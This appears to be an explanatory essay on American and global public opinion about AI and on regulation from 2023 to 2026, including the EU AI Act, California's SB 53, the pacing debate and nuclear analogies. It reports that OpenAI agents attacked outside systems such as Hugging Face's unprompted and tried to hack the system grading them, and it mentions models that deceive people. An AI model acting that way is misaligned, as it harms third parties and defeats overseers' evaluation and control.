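### What repeated polls show

Since 2022, Pew Research Center has used the same wording to ask Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel, overall, more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The 2021 version asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples, so its figures are slightly less comparable. The age figures come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

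| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| Summer 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

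Nearly all the increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and the extinction statement in May 2023, so the poll can't separate the effects of the product and the warnings. Concern then stayed almost level for three years, although AI became far more capable and the warnings continued. If stories of catastrophe had been the main cause of public concern, that concern would probably have kept rising.

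Although overall concern has held steady, since 2023 it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Worry about jobs may explain some of the rise among younger adults. Pew found that 71 per cent of adults now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61 to 73 per cent.

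Many people also doubt that the government will manage AI well. In a Pew survey from March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI (The Next Web, 2026). These figures do not measure support for regulation, because someone who wants strict rules may doubt that the government will write them. The gap between the parties may partly reflect which one held the White House.

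Elsewhere, hope and worry about AI have both grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Ipsos surveys of 30 countries. In many of them, the share of people who said AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025. The share who said AI products make them nervous also rose, to 52 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). More than 80 per cent of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within five years. Singapore is rich and highly educated, so ignorance of technology probably doesn't fully explain these expectations.

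The way pollsters ask affects how divided people look. Pew asks whether people are more excited than worried, more worried than excited, or equally both. Americans are clearly more worried than excited, but more than a third feel both equally. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), almost as many people called themselves excited as nervous, and many said they were both. Neither poll measures awe directly. People can be excited about a product just because it is useful, and AI can astonish people who aren't pleased about it.

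## Have AI narratives changed when and how AI is regulated?

Governments stepped up their work on AI in 2023, the year Americans' concern about it jumped. The table lists the main steps since then and what happened to each.

| Date | Step | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months | No company paused |
| October 2023 | President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety | President Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
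| November 2023 | International summit at Bletchley Park, England | A declaration and a British testing institute, but no binding rules |
| August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force | Some rules took effect in 2025; that November the European Commission proposed delaying others |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, a law on the most advanced models | In force since January 2026 |
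| December 2025 | Trump orders federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws | Congress had still not overridden state laws a year later |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign a safety accord at the White House | Voluntary |

ChatGPT, the extinction warnings and a rush of investment all arrived within about six months, so timing alone can't show which of them led to a later rule. When officials cited a particular narrative as their reason for a rule, that is better evidence that it influenced them.

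### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

More than 30,000 people signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not paused because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

The shorter statement about extinction, published that May, had a clearer effect, as it helped to produce a summit at Bletchley and a British institute to test advanced models. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in a speech in October, less than a week before the summit. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But in the same speech Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

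Fiction may have had some influence on President Biden's executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a murderous AI and had found more to worry about. Biden had also seen faked images of himself and heard how well software could copy a voice. Officials had been working on the order for months, so the film probably added urgency at most.

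### A European law older than ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The draft mostly treated AI as a matter of product safety, with strict duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The extinction warnings cannot explain why Europe began regulating AI. They might help explain why lawmakers later added duties for general-purpose models, but ChatGPT itself is an equally good explanation.

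Oldenburg and Papyshev write that research on present harms, such as bias and surveillance, informed the Act. They also describe political scientist Onur Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the draft, in which respondents disagreed about what AI is and how far law can steer it. Competing stories therefore reached the lawmakers, but learning which of them changed the text would require matching the responses to later amendments.

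The Act's duties start in stages. Bans on a few uses began in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models began that August. Rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until August 2028. It pointed to unfinished technical standards, which were a real obstacle because companies could not yet follow them. Large European companies had also asked for a two-year delay that summer. The Commission was worried about Europe falling behind in AI, and this story of a race made the delay easier to grant.

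### Washington reverses itself twice

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety". The speech matched the policy, but the election explains the timing of the repeal well enough, since Republicans had promised it in their 2024 platform.

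The second reversal is more revealing because it went against the administration's politics. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models before release. It was responding to a new class of models that could find security flaws in software extremely quickly. Anthropic had withheld the first, Mythos, from the public, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then matched its abilities.

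Officials could check for themselves what Anthropic's model could do, whereas nobody could check a prediction of extinction. A rival's model could do the same things, and the Commerce Department was signing agreements to test models from other companies. This is evidence against the sceptical view that Anthropic had simply told a frightening story about its own product.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Congress had not passed an AI safety law to make this possible. Officials moved quickly where they already had the power to stop something before it started, as the Board of Trade did with new railway lines.

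The next step, a voluntary framework that leading companies and the government agreed on in August, was less open. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. Companies that are not allowed to read the tests cannot prepare for them.

### California and the fight over state laws

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size, regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise safety concerns.

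Between the two bills, a group of experts appointed by Newsom drew lessons from tobacco companies, the oil industry and the early internet. The group recommended more transparency, partly because tobacco and oil companies had known about harms that the public had not. The sponsor of SB 53 drew on the group's report, so the influence of historical analogies on this law is unusually well documented. But SB 53 also required much less of companies than the vetoed bill would have, which may be the main reason it became law.

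Opponents of state AI laws want Congress to override those laws (pre-emption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House later proposed a legislative framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, listed the framework in July 2026 as proposed but not enacted.

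Aviation companies also complained about conflicting state laws in the 1920s, but they asked for federal licences and inspections to replace them. Overriding state AI laws (pre-emption) with little to replace them would be different. Anthropic has said it opposes pre-emption unless strict federal rules come with it. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own draft bill included pre-emption in October 2026, and that one of its policy officials had to retreat from parts of the bill.

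### The dispute over pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had 1,171 signatures. They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too quickly for people to understand or control it. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but they did not ask for a pause.

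Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have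 to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an agency has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control, but Sacks meant that large companies would use regulation to keep out small ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his reasoning in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb".

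A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose, as an invented example, that audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it.

A law can avoid this by exempting small companies, as California did when it applied the heaviest duties in SB 53 only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. An exemption that addresses Sacks's objection would leave some of that danger unaddressed.

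### Are the warnings self-serving?

Anthropic stands to gain from a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the company was leading the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows every company equally tends to keep the leader ahead. The 1938 US aviation law similarly benefited established airlines. Karpf's conclusion does not depend on Amodei being insincere, since even an honest competitor is a poor choice to oversee the competition.

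The claim that the warnings are advertising is harder to support. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies rarely promote shares with such warnings. The warning does not prove that Anthropic is deeply convinced of the danger, however, because companies can be sued for leaving known risks out of a prospectus.

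Private warnings are better evidence, because employees who warn their managers are not trying to impress customers. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, well before Anthropic existed. He says the company recently delayed training its next model by six weeks, which would be a large sacrifice for publicity alone, though most of the details available to outsiders come from Anthropic.

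The warnings have worked badly as a way to win over politicians. Curi found lawmakers in both parties tired of executives who promise prosperity and warn of doom in the same appearance. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. This is some evidence against the idea that the warnings are a clever lobbying plan, although a plan can fail and investors may react differently to the same warnings.

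Anthropic also gave officials a reason to distrust it. Amodei attended the White House gathering on 29 September without mentioning that the company's models had caused safety incidents involving government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published an account the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the government once it had finished its reviews.

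In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the least sensible voices warning about AI had dominated in 2023 and 2024 and had made a backlash inevitable. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. That view is convenient for someone whose company was then trying to catch up, but it is still reasonable, since researchers can now study models that deceive people and break into computers.

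OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, which is evidence of the danger regardless of anyone's motives. Amodei also forecasts that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the whole internet. The incident supports this forecast only in part, because it shows that agents can carry out such attacks but not how fast their abilities will grow or how well defenders will keep up.

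### Why the incidents have not produced a law

The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked as a group. According to Amodei, some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and they tried to hack the system grading their performance. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was minimal.

Amodei names the incident as a reason for changing his mind. Its effect on the employees is less certain. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) links their statement to the incident, but the statement is about automated research and does not mention any incident.

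Basu describes the September accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page promise of "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", left the industry to police itself. The same day, he ordered the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, adopting the industry's most ambitious claim.

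Parliament acted within three months of the Armagh rail disaster. On 2 December 2026, more than four months after the employees' statement, VandeHei and Allen could report no new laws and no real enforcement. The two cases differ in ways that probably explain this:

- Armagh killed dozens of people, while the AI incidents left damaged systems and embarrassed companies.
- Armagh's inspector could point to a missing brake. No single device would have prevented the AI incidents, and much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies involved.
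- Most British railways had already fitted much of the equipment by 1889. AI companies would have to accept new limits during a fierce race for customers and investment.

The White House also sees beating China as essential, which makes it hard for it to accept any rule that slows American companies. So far the incidents have had an effect more like that of the 1830 steamboat explosion at Memphis, which led to research but no immediate legislation.

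A law's effect also depends on how it defines a disaster. Anthropic's draft bill defined a catastrophic incident as one that causes at least 50 deaths, which Curi reports drew a backlash. None of the 2026 incidents would meet that definition. The threshold has precedents in state law, and it means companies don't have to report every fault as a catastrophe. But a reporting duty that begins only at 50 deaths would not help anyone learn from near misses.

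### Is AI like the bomb?

People who propose rules for AI often borrow from the rules for nuclear weapons and nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this. The best-known idea is an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons.

The researchers Hatz reviewed found many problems with applying the nuclear model to AI. Software is easy to copy and hard to see, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium. Private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled early nuclear technology. Countries also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some researchers would therefore regulate the specialised chips that AI needs, since few companies make them. But chips give off no radiation that detectors could find, and a thief can copy a trained AI model without needing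 all the chips used to train it.

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where it does not hold, because we can also learn from failed policies. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as a way to preserve America's lead. China could see an American plan to pace AI in much the same way. Another study, of wartime spying on the atomic bomb project, warns against leaving safety research until the last moment in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals behind.

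This defence is fair, but the review was very unlikely to find the analogy useless, because Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history and made recommendations from them. Someone who thought the comparison was useless would probably not have written such a work. The review shows how researchers use the analogy, but it cannot show that the analogy leads to better policy than a comparison with aviation or banking.

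The historian Adam Tooze (2026) distrusts such comparisons altogether. He argues in *Against historic normalization* that people turn to history when they are uncertain and tend to choose stories that ended tolerably well. The world survived the nuclear arms race, so calling AI a new arms race implies that the world will survive this one too. He thinks this hides how new the situation is.

Tooze's main example is the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The government paid for it, and ending it would not have crashed the stock market. Private fortunes and debt fund AI development, so stopping it could do serious economic damage, which gives politicians a strong reason not to try.

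This objection works well against one analogy but less well against analogies in general, because private investors also paid for Britain's railways. Not all the comparisons are reassuring, either. Hatz found researchers citing the Baruch Plan because it failed. But Tooze is right that survivors write the history, so it includes only disasters that someone lived to investigate.

### What might transfer

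The employees' statement says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI. If so, pacing does not yet show regulatory lag in the sense used for railways, because no workable remedy exists. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's proposal for federal rules because its most important duties, such as outside audits, depend on earlier steps that the proposal leaves out. Other remedies are ready now, with models in aviation, nuclear power, insurance and banking.

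Independent accident investigation is the easiest practice to copy. The evaluation group METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, but unlike American air investigators it has no legal power to summon witnesses. IFP, a think tank, wants Congress to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. The main difficulty is that investigations are slow. An air crash inquiry can take a year and still help, because the same type of plane will still be flying. An AI company may have replaced the model by then, although its training methods and supervision habits would probably last longer.

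Congress eventually separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. The US government's centre for testing AI models belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business and once promoted flying. Moving the centre out of the department would remove this conflict of interest, but the centre would still need independent experts. They are as scarce in AI as they were in nuclear power in 1954, since most people who understand the largest models work for the companies that build them. IFP proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the centre. Some researchers in Hatz's review suggest that private auditors check a company's management and security while a public body tests its models for the most serious dangers.

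Insurers wrote America's first electrical wiring rules because they paid for the fires. They could write rules for common AI failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's records, if courts held someone liable for the damage. But insurers need past claims to learn from, and they can't cover a loss larger than their capital, as reactor owners found in the 1950s.

Amodei's embedded evaluators resemble the officials who work inside large banks. The comparison is useful but makes the current arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers, while Anthropic chose to let its evaluators in, though a law could change that. Inspectors working inside a company would also see problems sooner than an agency that waits for reports, so embedding them is the best answer to the problem of speed. But inspectors who share an office with company staff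 for years may become reluctant to embarrass them.

All these institutions learn mainly from failures, but some warnings about AI concern a failure that nobody could recover from. Edward Teller's reactor committee had the same problem, so it made designers imagine the worst accident in advance. Hatz describes a modern version called "affirmative safety", in which developers must show beforehand that a risk is below a set limit. Reactor designers could calculate how much heat and radioactive material a core contained, but AI developers have no comparable figure for the upper limit of what a future model could do. Neither they nor a regulator could therefore be sure that they had imagined the worst case.
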